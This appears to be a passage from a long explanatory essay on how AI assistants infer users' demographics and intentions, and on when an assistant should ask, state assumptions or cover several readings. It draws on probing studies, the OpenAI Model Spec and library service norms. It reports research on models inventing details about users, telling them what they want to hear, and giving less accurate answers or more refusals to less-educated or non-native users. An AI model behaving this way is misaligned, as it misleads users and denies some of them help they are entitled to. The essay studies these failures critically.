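Those results for names can be consistent with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's near-perfect probes, because an AUC only measures ranking. A probe can score close to 1 if names common among Black Americans reliably produce a slightly higher reading than names common among White Americans, even when both readings are weak. The model may have the association and still reasonably answer "unknown".

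Artificial conversations also contain far more cues than real ones. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built conversations in which the user mentioned six things in a row that people stereotypically associate with one group. After six rounds on stereotypically Asian interests, such as miso soup, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after six rounds on neutral subjects. The dating profiles were real, but people wrote them to describe themselves, which someone asking for a coffee shop isn't doing.

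The experiments also measured accuracy differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether what a model infers from a name or job matches the population, while the study of real conversations tested whether the guess is right about an individual. A model could do perfectly on the first test and badly on the second, because many nurses are men and many beer drinkers are women.

Finally, a probe that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial messages with explicit cues scored about 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. The target here was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user, whether or not it was true. So models do seem to hold recoverable guesses about people in ordinary conversations, at least when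 they are made to choose an answer, though the guesses are not very accurate.

An inaccurate guess can still affect an answer. Assistants with memory may also be moving away from the weak cues of a single conversation, and a model can infer far more from a name, a job and two years of questions than from one chat about a coffee shop. According to a figure Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024.

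### Guesses on request and invented details

Some models will name a stranger's traits on almost no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no information about who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They told the models to work out the questioner's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in a city. A typical reply to the cruise question described a White, well-off, educated woman from a city. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named traits for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Across the questions, models that did guess tended to describe the questioner as male, White, urban, educated and well-off.

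These rates reflect the models' obedience to instructions more than their behavior in ordinary use, because the instructions offered two options for each trait and didn't mention "unknown". When Panda and colleagues added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, the models almost stopped guessing gender and race, though some still guessed that the questioner was educated.

Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that the guesses affect ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question in three ways: with no information about the user, for a man, and for a woman. The plain answer was slightly closer to the version for whichever gender the model had guessed. They take this as evidence of silent personalization. But a model that associates cybersecurity with men may add something for a woman who asks about it and nothing for a man. The plain answer would then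 resemble the man's even if the model hadn't guessed the user's gender when writing it.

GPT-5 declined to name a questioner's gender or to give career advice "as a woman", yet a note about sport changed which careers it recommended. Designers therefore can't assume that cues to a trait have no effect just because a model declines to mention the trait.

Models also make up details that no cue suggests. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary user, such as that she is a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat. The models then did six tasks for her, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing her apartment. Another model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into restatements of the facts, reasonable extensions, stereotypes and fabrications. A person independently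 labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the model 95% of the time on which ones the facts didn't justify.

Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or fabrications, with fabrications about three times as common. The rate varied by task, from 27% for the gift to 58% for the apartment, where the models were given only climbing and a cat to work from and had to either make up the furniture or decline to describe it.

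The tasks therefore account for much of the headline figure. A letter of recommendation has to praise something, so models wrote that the user had mentored junior colleagues. This probably doesn't mean the models believed she had. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. The models can evidently identify what the facts support, but they go beyond them when a writing task calls for more.

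Invented details about a user do more damage if the assistant saves them. In a small trial, Sun and colleagues had models update profiles of two imaginary users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with about 125 inferred attributes, though this total is inflated because the instructions told the models to keep what they had already recorded. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because the user had later contradicted it.

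Models occasionally recognise individual users as well as inferring their traits. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the names and email addresses of real people, some of them well known. The models behaved slightly differently towards some of the people they recognised, and rarely mentioned this in their written reasoning.

### Holding a guess and acting on it

A language model can encode a guess about its user in its activations without acting on it in its answer, because these are separate steps. Researchers have found such guesses in the activations with little sign of them in the answers, and answers that act on a guess with little sign of it in the activations.

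Asking an assistant what it has inferred about you is a poor way to find out. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models "What is my race?" and similar questions after the conversations full of stereotypes. The models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, though the probes showed that their internal representation of the user had shifted. Less direct requests sometimes revealed the inference. After stereotypically Asian topics, Llama 3.1 wrote a story about a festival "from my culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

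A model's answers can also change with a user's dialect when it makes no measurable guess about the user's race. In the comparison of demographic cues, one small model never identified users as Black when they wrote in African American English, but its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than those of any other model tested. The wording itself seems to have changed the answers, so a rule that covered only inferences would miss this effect.

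Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce a model's use of a trait without removing its knowledge of that trait. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features in Gemma 2. This made the model less likely to match jobs to genders or races by stereotype, but it remained just as good at identifying which names belong to which group. Their prompts asked the model to pair words, which is very different from advising a user. In one case, however, removing features that seemed relevant to education made the bias worse.

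Stopping a model from guessing looks harder. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried steering models towards "no information" about the user, but this generally failed, and answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Steering worked much better when they pushed the model back towards a group the user had stated. In the later study of real conversations, they told models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, and this helped only with the political questions.

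Even a more successful method would have to define what counts as inferring a trait. A model has to understand that "as a father" refers to a man, or it will misread the rest of the message. It needs to know that Jamal is a name, and much of what it knows about names is who tends to have them. The model forms these associations as it reads, so a rule against ever inferring a trait would forbid some of what it does to understand a message. The rule would also be hard to check. Outsiders can't examine the activations of a private model, and the developers who can would have to decide how strong a signal must be to count as an inference.

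A rule about acting on inferences is much easier to test. Someone can send the career question once with boxing in memory and once with netball, repeat this for many pairs of jobs, and compare the answers. This test needs no access to the weights, works whether the model guessed the user's gender or linked the sport to the job directly, and can be repeated whenever the developer changes the model. It will miss the effects of cues that nobody thought to try, so finding no difference between sports is little evidence about names or dialect. Similarly, a library can check whether patrons who look poor get the same help as everyone else, though nobody can check what a librarian privately thinks of them.

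Designers can also make rules about guesses the assistant writes down. Telling a user "as a woman, you may prefer" or saving "urban professional" to a profile is already an action, and it leaves text that someone can inspect. Plain instructions may be enough to make a large difference here, as they were in Panda and colleagues' experiment once "unknown" became an acceptable answer.

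## When to ask and when to infer

Someone types the name of a painkiller and asks how much is safe to take. The amount differs for adults and children, and the message doesn't mention who the medicine is for. An assistant has four ways to deal with this gap:

- Answer the likeliest reading. The assistant gives the adult dose and leaves it there.
- Answer and state the assumption. It gives the adult dose and adds, "This is for an adult."
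- Cover the main readings. It gives one line for adults and one for children.
- Ask. "Is this for an adult or a child?"

Asking is best for some requests and inferring for others. To choose between them, a designer can estimate how much trouble each would cause users on average, counting both the harm from wrong guesses and the bother of answering questions.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

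This approach comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and could open their calendar or draft an appointment. From the words of a message, LookOut estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask or act. The expected value of acting is:

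value of acting = p × (value if the user wanted it) + (1 − p) × (value if they didn't)

The other two options have formulas of the same shape, and the program picks the one that scores highest. If the user didn't want an appointment, a question is usually less of a nuisance than a calendar window, but if they did, the question just delays them. So LookOut did nothing when p was low, acted when it was high, and asked in between. Users could set the two thresholds.

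The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be more certain before it acts. Someone in a rush loses more if the program fails to help, so it should act on weaker evidence.

An assistant asked a question can't sensibly do nothing, but it can state an assumption or cover several readings. Both options fit the broader principles that Horvitz proposed. He wanted software to limit the harm from poor guesses, and to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when it was unsure. For example, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

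### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier with costs than with values. All the numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the question about the painkiller concerns an adult. Giving the adult dose for a child costs 100. Asking costs 2, because every user has to type a reply and wait. Covering both cases costs 1, for the extra line to read. The expected costs are:

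- inferring: 10% × 100 = 10
- asking: 2
- covering both: 1

Suppose the assistant states its assumption, and we assign a penalty of 0.5 for reading the extra sentence. If one in five of the people asking about a child overlook it, the expected penalty is 0.5 + (10% × 20% × 100) = 2.5. This assigns no penalty for having to correct the assistant.

Covering both cases wins. The silent guess does much worse than anything else, even though it is right nine times out of ten.

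Inferring is the best option when a wrong guess is very unlikely or would do little harm. If the user has said that they are 40 and that the tablets are for themselves, the chance of a wrong guess might fall to 0.1%, which would make the expected harm of inferring 0.1. If the user only wants to know what the medicine tastes like, a guess could still be wrong because the children's version may be flavoured, but the harm might be 4 instead of 100. The table also includes two requests for which another option is best.

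| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Infer | State assumption | Cover readings | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, patient not mentioned | 10% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | **1** | 2 |
| Dose, user has said it's for themselves, aged 40 | 0.1% | 100 | **0.1** | 0.52 | 1 | 2 |
| Taste of the medicine | 10% | 4 | **0.4** | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |
| Colleges in Rochester (New York or Minnesota?) | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | **0.8** | 3 | 2 |
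| "I need something about lithium" | 60% | 20 | 12 | 2.9 | 6 | **2** |

The assistant can answer the Rochester question and state its assumption, because a wrong guess does little harm and the user can easily correct it. Asking is better for the lithium request because no reading is very likely, and an answer that covered homework, medicine, mining shares and groundwater would be long.

The cost of 2 for asking is based on the assumption that the reply resolves the ambiguity. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of robots that have to act on possibly ambiguous instructions, gives the general condition that asking is worthwhile only if the reply cuts the expected cost of the decision by more than the question costs. If the assistant asks "Who is it for?" and the user replies "My daughter", the assistant still doesn't know whether she is a child or an adult. "Is this for an adult or a child?" is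 a better question, and the answer reveals less about the family.

Derner's condition also assumes that the probabilities are right. In the dose example, inferring beats covering both cases only when the assistant is more than 99% sure. If a model following the rule put its chance of being right at 99.5% when it was 90%, it would guess silently, with an expected loss of 10 instead of the 1 it would lose by covering both cases. Nobody can estimate what a stranger means to the nearest percentage point. Where a mistake could injure someone, it would be safer for designers to make covering both cases or asking the default than to rely on the model's confidence.

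Averages also don't show who is harmed. If 100 people ask about the dose and the assistant guesses without saying so, the guess does no harm to 90 of them and 100 units of harm to each of the other ten. A model with a fixed default would fail the same parents every time.

The rule also can't account for readings the assistant hasn't thought of, because the assistant can't assign them probabilities. No list of likely readings would have helped the student who asked for *Oranges and Peaches*. When no reading fits well, the assistant needs to ask an open question, such as where the user came across the title.

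People seem to make a similar trade-off when they talk to each other. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose how to reply to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Participants who didn't know the customer's taste were more likely to list everything if the menu was short, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted if it was long. In a second experiment, people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. They were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but whether there was any uncertainty at all mattered more. Both experiments used imagined scenes, and people may behave differently in real ones.

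### Guessing what kind of answer someone wants

People who ask the same question can also want different kinds of response. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks "Was I in the wrong?" may want a verdict or comfort. When models infer which one the person wants, they often wrongly assume it is comfort.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied how such guesses contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. They took 500 messages from each of six collections and had models write three guesses about what was in the sender's mind. In the three collections of requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of the responses on average. One of these three contained posts from a Reddit forum where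 people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose only posts by people who were in the wrong. For these posts, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a more general sample of chatbot conversations, the models' guesses were mostly about creative writing.

To test whether these assumptions affect the answers, Cheng and colleagues had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user is right or wants emotional support. They trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the activations along the probes' directions. Strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted validation or support made the answers more validating, and weakening them made the answers less so. Answer quality, as scored by another model, fell by at most about 10% over the range of steering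 they used. When they steered directly against sycophancy instead, quality fell by more than half in the worst case.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy by changing what a model assumes about a user's purpose. It doesn't show that the directions match their labels exactly. Steering towards "the user wants objectivity" made the models hedge more, which the researchers hadn't expected. Steering also had little effect on whether models accepted a user's flawed premise or got factual questions wrong.

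One result was that scoring assumptions about the user before answering could make the answer more sycophantic. This is a concern for any plan to have an assistant write down its assumptions first. A private note such as "the user is looking for reassurance" may just strengthen the guess, and the user can correct it only if the assistant shows it to them.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn these assumptions from conversations between people, who expect different things from each other than from a machine. They asked crowdworkers whether a message called for information, reassurance or comfort. The messages were to another person in one task and to an AI system in the other. The table shows how often the crowdworkers chose reassurance or comfort.

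| Messages | To a person | To an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Written to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |
| Posts from the Reddit forum | 68% | 54% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tasks were worded differently. Crowdworkers judged what the asker was seeking in messages to a person, but for messages to an AI system, they imagined asking the question themselves and chose what support they would expect. Someone might expect a list of bullet points from an assistant even when they want comfort.

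Even in the AI condition, more than half the choices were for reassurance or comfort. An assistant that assumed everyone wants a blunt verdict would be wrong about as often as it was right, so it makes sense to cover both needs. This can take as little as two sentences: "You should have told her sooner. It's understandable that you were dreading it." What the user hopes to hear is a reason to change the answer's tone, but not its judgment of whether they behaved badly.

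### How often models ask

Models can often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the task was to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

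These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers told the models to answer the questions. They also sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that named all three actresses would presumably have counted as an ordinary answer, though it may be the best reply available. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions.

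Asking more often isn't enough if the assistant asks at the wrong time or about the wrong thing. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested models in longer conversations with six types of user. Most models asked too little as the conversation went on. But when users refused to clarify, the models kept asking when they should have answered.

In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming assistants, one task used the vague word "organize". GPT-5 Coder asked about the sort order. Weaker models asked about side issues, such as the structure of the items, or picked ascending order without asking.

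Su and Cardie suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers reward models for responses that human raters find helpful, and a confident answer to one reading of a request can look more helpful than a question. Developers can change the rewards. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model to identify the object someone is referring to, with a fixed penalty for each question and a reward for the answer that the question leads to. This builds the expected-cost rule into training, because the model does well only if its questions improve its answers by more than the penalty. *CLAIM* (2026) trains a single model to decide whether to answer or ask, and which kind of missing information to ask about.

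Somebody has to decide how heavily to penalize an assistant for asking a clarifying question. If the penalty is too low, the assistant asks too many questions, and if it is too high, the assistant guesses silently. A single penalty for all requests would also ignore the main point of the worked example, that the same question can be a nuisance when someone asks about taste and well worth asking when they ask about a dose.

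### What a question costs the user

The usual objection to clarifying questions is that they annoy people and delay the help they came for, and they often do. Many of the patrons in the Texas library chats were in a hurry, and a parent with a feverish toddler at three in the morning doesn't want to be interviewed. Everyone who gets a question has to spend time on it, including the majority for whom the guess would have been right.

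The rule already accounts for this, which is why asking is the best choice in only one row of the table. When an assistant does need to ask, one question is often enough, provided it's the one whose answer would change the reply most. If the assistant states an assumption instead, the user needs to reply only if it is wrong. The assistant can also answer the most likely reading of the request and put its question at the end, so that a user who ignores the question still has an answer to work with. LookOut also let users ignore its question. If they didn't respond, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

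People may tolerate questions better than the objection implies. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people each used an assistant to work through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied and felt that the assistant had understood them better. However, the researchers had screened the questions for relevance, and each question offered two options and explained their advantages and drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues also summarise earlier research on search engines, which found that poor clarifying questions hindered people.

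The same experiment found that asking questions can also make people less likely to catch mistakes. Each person saw three answers, and the researchers had planted a mistake in two of them, so that both broke one of the three firm requirements for the decision. The people who had answered questions spent less time checking, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had touched on. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, respect their preference, and still miss the installation deadline. Being asked about the installation seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it.

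The answers that followed the questions also fitted people's preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. It also can't show whether questions make a model's answers more accurate, because the researchers had prepared the answers, including the mistakes. Zheng and colleagues do mention other research that reports better results after clarifying questions, for example in preparing data for analysis.

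Asking a question can remove one error but make others harder to catch. Designers should therefore have the assistant finish as a librarian does, by checking its answer against everything the user has stated. The assistant should also show the result of that check, for example, "This lock has a keypad, and the installer can come on Thursday, within your week."

### OpenAI's guidance on intent and questions

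The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a rule much like Horvitz's. The assistant must weigh how much harm a wrong assumption would do against how much a question would bother the user. It should first try to fill the gap from context or trusted sources. It should then attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. Instead of asking a trivial question, it should state an assumption that the user can correct.

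The examples in the 2025 version cover all four options:

- For popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume New York, say so, and invite a correction. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation.
- For "Who's on the roster of the giants?", it should ask which of three teams the user means or give a comprehensive answer. It may go straight to the San Francisco baseball team if its memory shows that the user is a fan.
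- For a Valentine's card to a husband, it should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't be much use.
- For questions to ask a nurse before a procedure, it should write "your nurse" and not "her".

The nurse example shows the easiest way to cover several readings, since neutral wording is right whatever the nurse's gender and requires nothing extra from the user. The Valentine's example is more debatable, since some people would rather react to a rough draft than answer a set of questions.

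Under the 2025 version, when a request's purpose is unclear, the assistant should assume that users mean well and want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This is a sensible starting point for ordinary requests, though people with less common needs will have to correct it, and guesses about harmful intent need separate treatment. The assistant should be more cautious when it can take actions, because a message sent to the wrong person is harder to take back than a wrong paragraph. OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations, since people who have to approve every trivial step may start approving everything automatically.

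OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and have to understand people's intentions when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should now address all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question if possible, and ask for clarification as needed. The new version also states that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's agency. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

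According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec separates what the user has said from what the model has inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays a user's bills stops to ask when a payee's bank details have changed.

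These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models don't yet fully do so. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are arguably one of these easy examples, since the likely loss is large and the question takes seconds to answer. A closer case, such as whether to ask about a Valentine's card or just write a draft, would give developers more to argue about.

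## Which inferred traits may change an answer

Under RUSA's competencies, librarians should establish details about a request such as format, language and prior knowledge. None of these details is a group trait like gender or religion. The competencies list them under collaborating with the patron, right after open and closed questions, so librarians presumably learn them by asking.

The rules on equal service cover group traits. Article V protects everyone's right to use a library whatever their origin, age, background or views. ALA's *Equity, Diversity, Inclusion, and Belonging*, an interpretation amended in May 2025, defines origin as the traits people are born into and can't change, and background as all the traits that result from their life experiences.

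Article V is about denying or cutting back someone's use of the library because of their background. Taken literally, background includes what a patron already knows, so a librarian who gives a beginner a good introductory book is treating them differently because of it, but isn't denying or cutting back their use of the library. An introduction to lithium that left out the danger of taking it with ibuprofen would give the beginner a worse answer. The competencies and the equal-service rules are compatible if answers may differ between people but nobody gets a worse one.

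The American Library Association doesn't equate fairness with identical treatment. Its policy manual contrasts formal equality, which "implies sameness", with equity, which takes people's differences into account. An assistant's designer still has to decide which differences should change an answer, especially when the assistant has only guessed them.

### The case for using group traits

Librarians do form impressions of the people they help, and an early recommendation program called Grundy copied this. Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) describes how Grundy simulated a librarian recommending novels to strangers.

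Grundy asked each new user to type a few words describing themselves. Some words triggered stereotypes. For example, "athletic" might trigger one for sporty people. A stereotype was a set of guesses about someone's character and tastes, such as how much violence they would tolerate in a novel, and each guess had a numerical confidence rating. Grundy combined the stereotypes into a profile and recorded the reasons for each entry. It then described a novel that fitted the profile. If the user turned the novel down, Grundy asked what was wrong with it and adjusted the profile.

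In Rich's test, people liked more of the books Grundy chose using its user profiles than of those it picked at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, and the test can't show whether stereotypes work better than asking people which novels they have enjoyed. Still, Grundy's use of stereotypes was more careful than that of many later systems. Users supplied the words that triggered the stereotypes and could reject any book Grundy recommended, losing about a minute to a wrong guess.

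The argument is stronger for medical, legal and cultural advice, where ignoring who someone is can do real damage. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects if someone takes it during pregnancy. A guilty plea that costs a citizen a small fine can get an immigrant deported. Flowers are a normal thing to send to many Christian families after a death, but they aren't customary at Jewish funerals. (In this last case the family's religion matters, and the religion of the person asking doesn't.)

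In *Towards a Unified User Modeling Language for Engineering Human Centered AI Systems* (2025), Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot propose that software use detailed user profiles, with optional fields for disability, personality, mood, culture and religion. As a demonstration, they gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, a user's profile and asked it for exercises to gain muscle. For a paraplegic man of 30, it suggested seated shoulder presses and rows. For a man of 80, it suggested light exercises such as modified push-ups, and told him to consult a doctor or fitness professional first. They didn't test whether users prefer such answers, which they acknowledge would take a user study.

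The first answer is clearly better than a standard one, since a man who can't move his legs can't do squats. The second is more doubtful, because the right exercises for the older man depend on his fitness and training history, and some 80-year-olds have lifted weights for decades. His age was in the profile, but the model used it to infer his fitness.

Another argument for using group traits is that ignoring them isn't neutral. Kowalski (2024), in *You Are Not Your User*, reminds librarians that their patrons differ from them. Librarians who know nothing about other people's lives will tend to assume that patrons are like librarians. Panda and colleagues found that models have defaults too, and tend to describe an unknown questioner as White, urban, educated and well-off. If an assistant writes for that person whenever it lacks information, other users get answers meant for somebody else.

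### What a profile does to individuals

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether demographic profiles help a model understand individuals or only their groups. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and had seven models answer 55 of its questions. The models had either no information about the person, a profile with details such as age, education, occupation, continent and social class, or a conversation about careers or investments. Other models had written the conversations to fit each person's profile.

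The researchers measured the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also measured how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's group. A random member of the group would be closer about half the time, so a rate well above 50% means the model makes people look more typical than they are.

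The table shows four of the larger models. The figures in the last column average the career and investment conversations.

| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, career conversation | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
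| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 55% | 44% |

Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, though only slightly for GPT-5.1. The same five models also pulled people towards their groups. To check whether this was chance, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the pull each time. In each of the five models, the real labels produced a stronger pull than at least 95% of the shuffles for all six traits tested.

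One paper concludes that profiles sacrifice individual distinctiveness. That is a little harsh. If you know only someone's age, job and continent, the group's typical answer is a sensible guess, though it will nearly always be more typical than the person is. Without profiles, the models also gave everyone much the same answers, so there was little individuality to lose. Such a profile is good enough for a pollster estimating what retired teachers think. But it can't distinguish one retired teacher from another, which an assistant needs to do when one of them wants advice about her own savings.

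Conversations reduced the pull towards the group's answers in all seven models. In a smaller check with 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also gave answers further from the group's than they did with a profile. Zhong and colleagues recommend that assistants with memory rely on what people say instead of on labels. However, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, matched people less well after the conversations than with no information, so moving away from the group's answers doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to the person's. A conversation about careers may contain very little about someone's views on religion or the police, and the model would do better to ask.

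Research has also found that some users get worse answers to factual questions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama model tended to be less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of the questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with less than 4% without a biography. Each question had one right answer, so the user's traits could not justify a different one.

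Those three models are long out of date, and later results are mixed. *The Personalization Trap* found that several of the stronger models it tested interpreted emotional situations more accurately when the profile described a privileged user. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found small gaps between groups in their study of real conversations, but they measured differences in advice, and their users didn't introduce themselves with a biography. The safest conclusion is that a description of the user can make factual answers worse, so designers have to check whether it does in their own model.

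### Making no assumptions while knowing about cultures

Knowing how cultures and generations differ can keep a librarian from misreading a patron, and ALA's division for academic libraries holds that librarians have to learn to deal competently with many cultures. But someone who knows a lot about a culture will find it hard not to expect certain things of its members, and the 2023 guidelines, reprinted in *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版*, ask library workers to make no assumptions.

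Librarians can use what they know about groups to decide what to offer, as with the Vietnamese books. ALA similarly recommends offering chairs with and without arms, and patrons can choose for themselves.

An assistant should similarly use its knowledge of groups to consider more possibilities, and let the user settle which one applies. For example, many Muslims and Jews avoid pork, and gelatin often comes from pigs, so the assistant has a reason to ask about diet before planning meals for anybody. But it can't tell from the name Fatima what a user eats.

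Librarians also talk about cultural humility, which originated in medical training in the 1990s as an alternative to cultural competence. The word "competence" can suggest that a librarian could finish learning how to treat, say, a Vietnamese patron. Cultural humility involves examining your own biases and expecting to get things wrong. ALA's *Cultural Humility* describes it as a chance to "see others as they are", and emphasizes that a librarian who makes a mistake should correct it, make amends and keep going. RUSA's 2022 draft guidelines called the patron the expert in what they want to know.

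This kind of humility depends on finding out about the mistake. A librarian who offends someone may see it in their face, but users rarely learn what an assistant has guessed about them. An assistant therefore has more reason than a librarian to avoid acting on such guesses.

### A test of four questions

Designers can ask four questions to decide whether a trait may change an answer. No library body has issued this test. It extends the norms above to a situation they weren't written for.

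1. Does the need turn on this trait? It does if the right answer for someone with the trait would be wrong or dangerously incomplete for someone without it. A statistical link isn't enough.
2. Did the person state it?
3. What would a wrong guess cost them? This includes insult and exposure as well as bad advice.
4. Could the answer do without it? Neutral wording might work, or covering both cases, or asking about the need directly.

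An assistant should leave a trait out of its answer if the user's need doesn't depend on it, even if the user has stated it. It should use relevant traits that the user has stated. The difficult cases are relevant traits that the user hasn't mentioned. The assistant should answer without guessing the trait if it can. Otherwise it should ask, unless a wrong guess would barely affect the user, in which case it can guess and say what it assumed.

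The first question matters most because traits are often proxies for something else. In the exercise advice, age was a proxy for fitness. In such cases, the assistant can ignore the trait and ask about what matters. Asking "How much do you exercise now?" is more useful and less intrusive than asking for a date of birth.

Stated facts include whatever follows from the meaning of the user's words. For example, someone who writes "I'm due in May and my midwife says I'm anaemic" has stated that she is pregnant, but someone who only asks about prams has not, because grandparents buy prams too.

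The test leaves out how likely the guess is to be right, which was central to calculating when to ask and when to infer. It applies even when a model seems able to tell with 95% accuracy that someone is a woman, because the model's confidence may be misplaced, its errors will keep affecting the same people, such as the woman who boxes, and even a correct guess may be intrusive. Leaving probability out will occasionally lead to an unnecessary question or a sentence that doesn't apply to the reader. That seems acceptable for traits, but an assistant should still weigh probabilities when inferring the purpose or format of a request.

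### Applying the test

The table assumes that the user hasn't stated the trait.

| Guess | Request | Does the need turn on it? | Cost of a wrong guess | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | "Explain my lease" | Yes | A text that is condescending or hard to follow | Write plainly for everyone |
| Language | Any | Yes | Small, and obvious at once | Reply in the language of the request |
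| Expertise | "What's the target serum level for lithium?" | Yes | Missing basics | Match the vocabulary, keep the warnings |
| Gender | "Which career would suit me?" | No | Fewer options, hard to notice | Leave it out |
| Religion | "Plan a week of dinners" | No, it turns on diet | Offence, or food they can't eat | Ask what they don't eat |
| Politics | "Summarise today's news" | No | A one-sided picture | Leave it out |
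| Pregnancy | "Can I take this medicine?" | Often | Serious harm, distress or exposure | Give the warning to everyone |

**Reading level.** Spelling mistakes are a poor guide to how well someone reads. They might come from a dyslexic engineer or from somebody typing on a bus. Short sentences and explained terms suit nearly all of these people, and experts lose only a little time. The assistant can then offer a simpler or more technical version and leave the choice to the user, as a librarian would. The facts should stay the same in every version. If a tenant has two weeks to object to a rent increase, the simple version has to include that deadline. ALA counts reading-level restrictions among the barriers that libraries should remove, and an assistant imposes such a restriction when it leaves out the difficult parts for some users.

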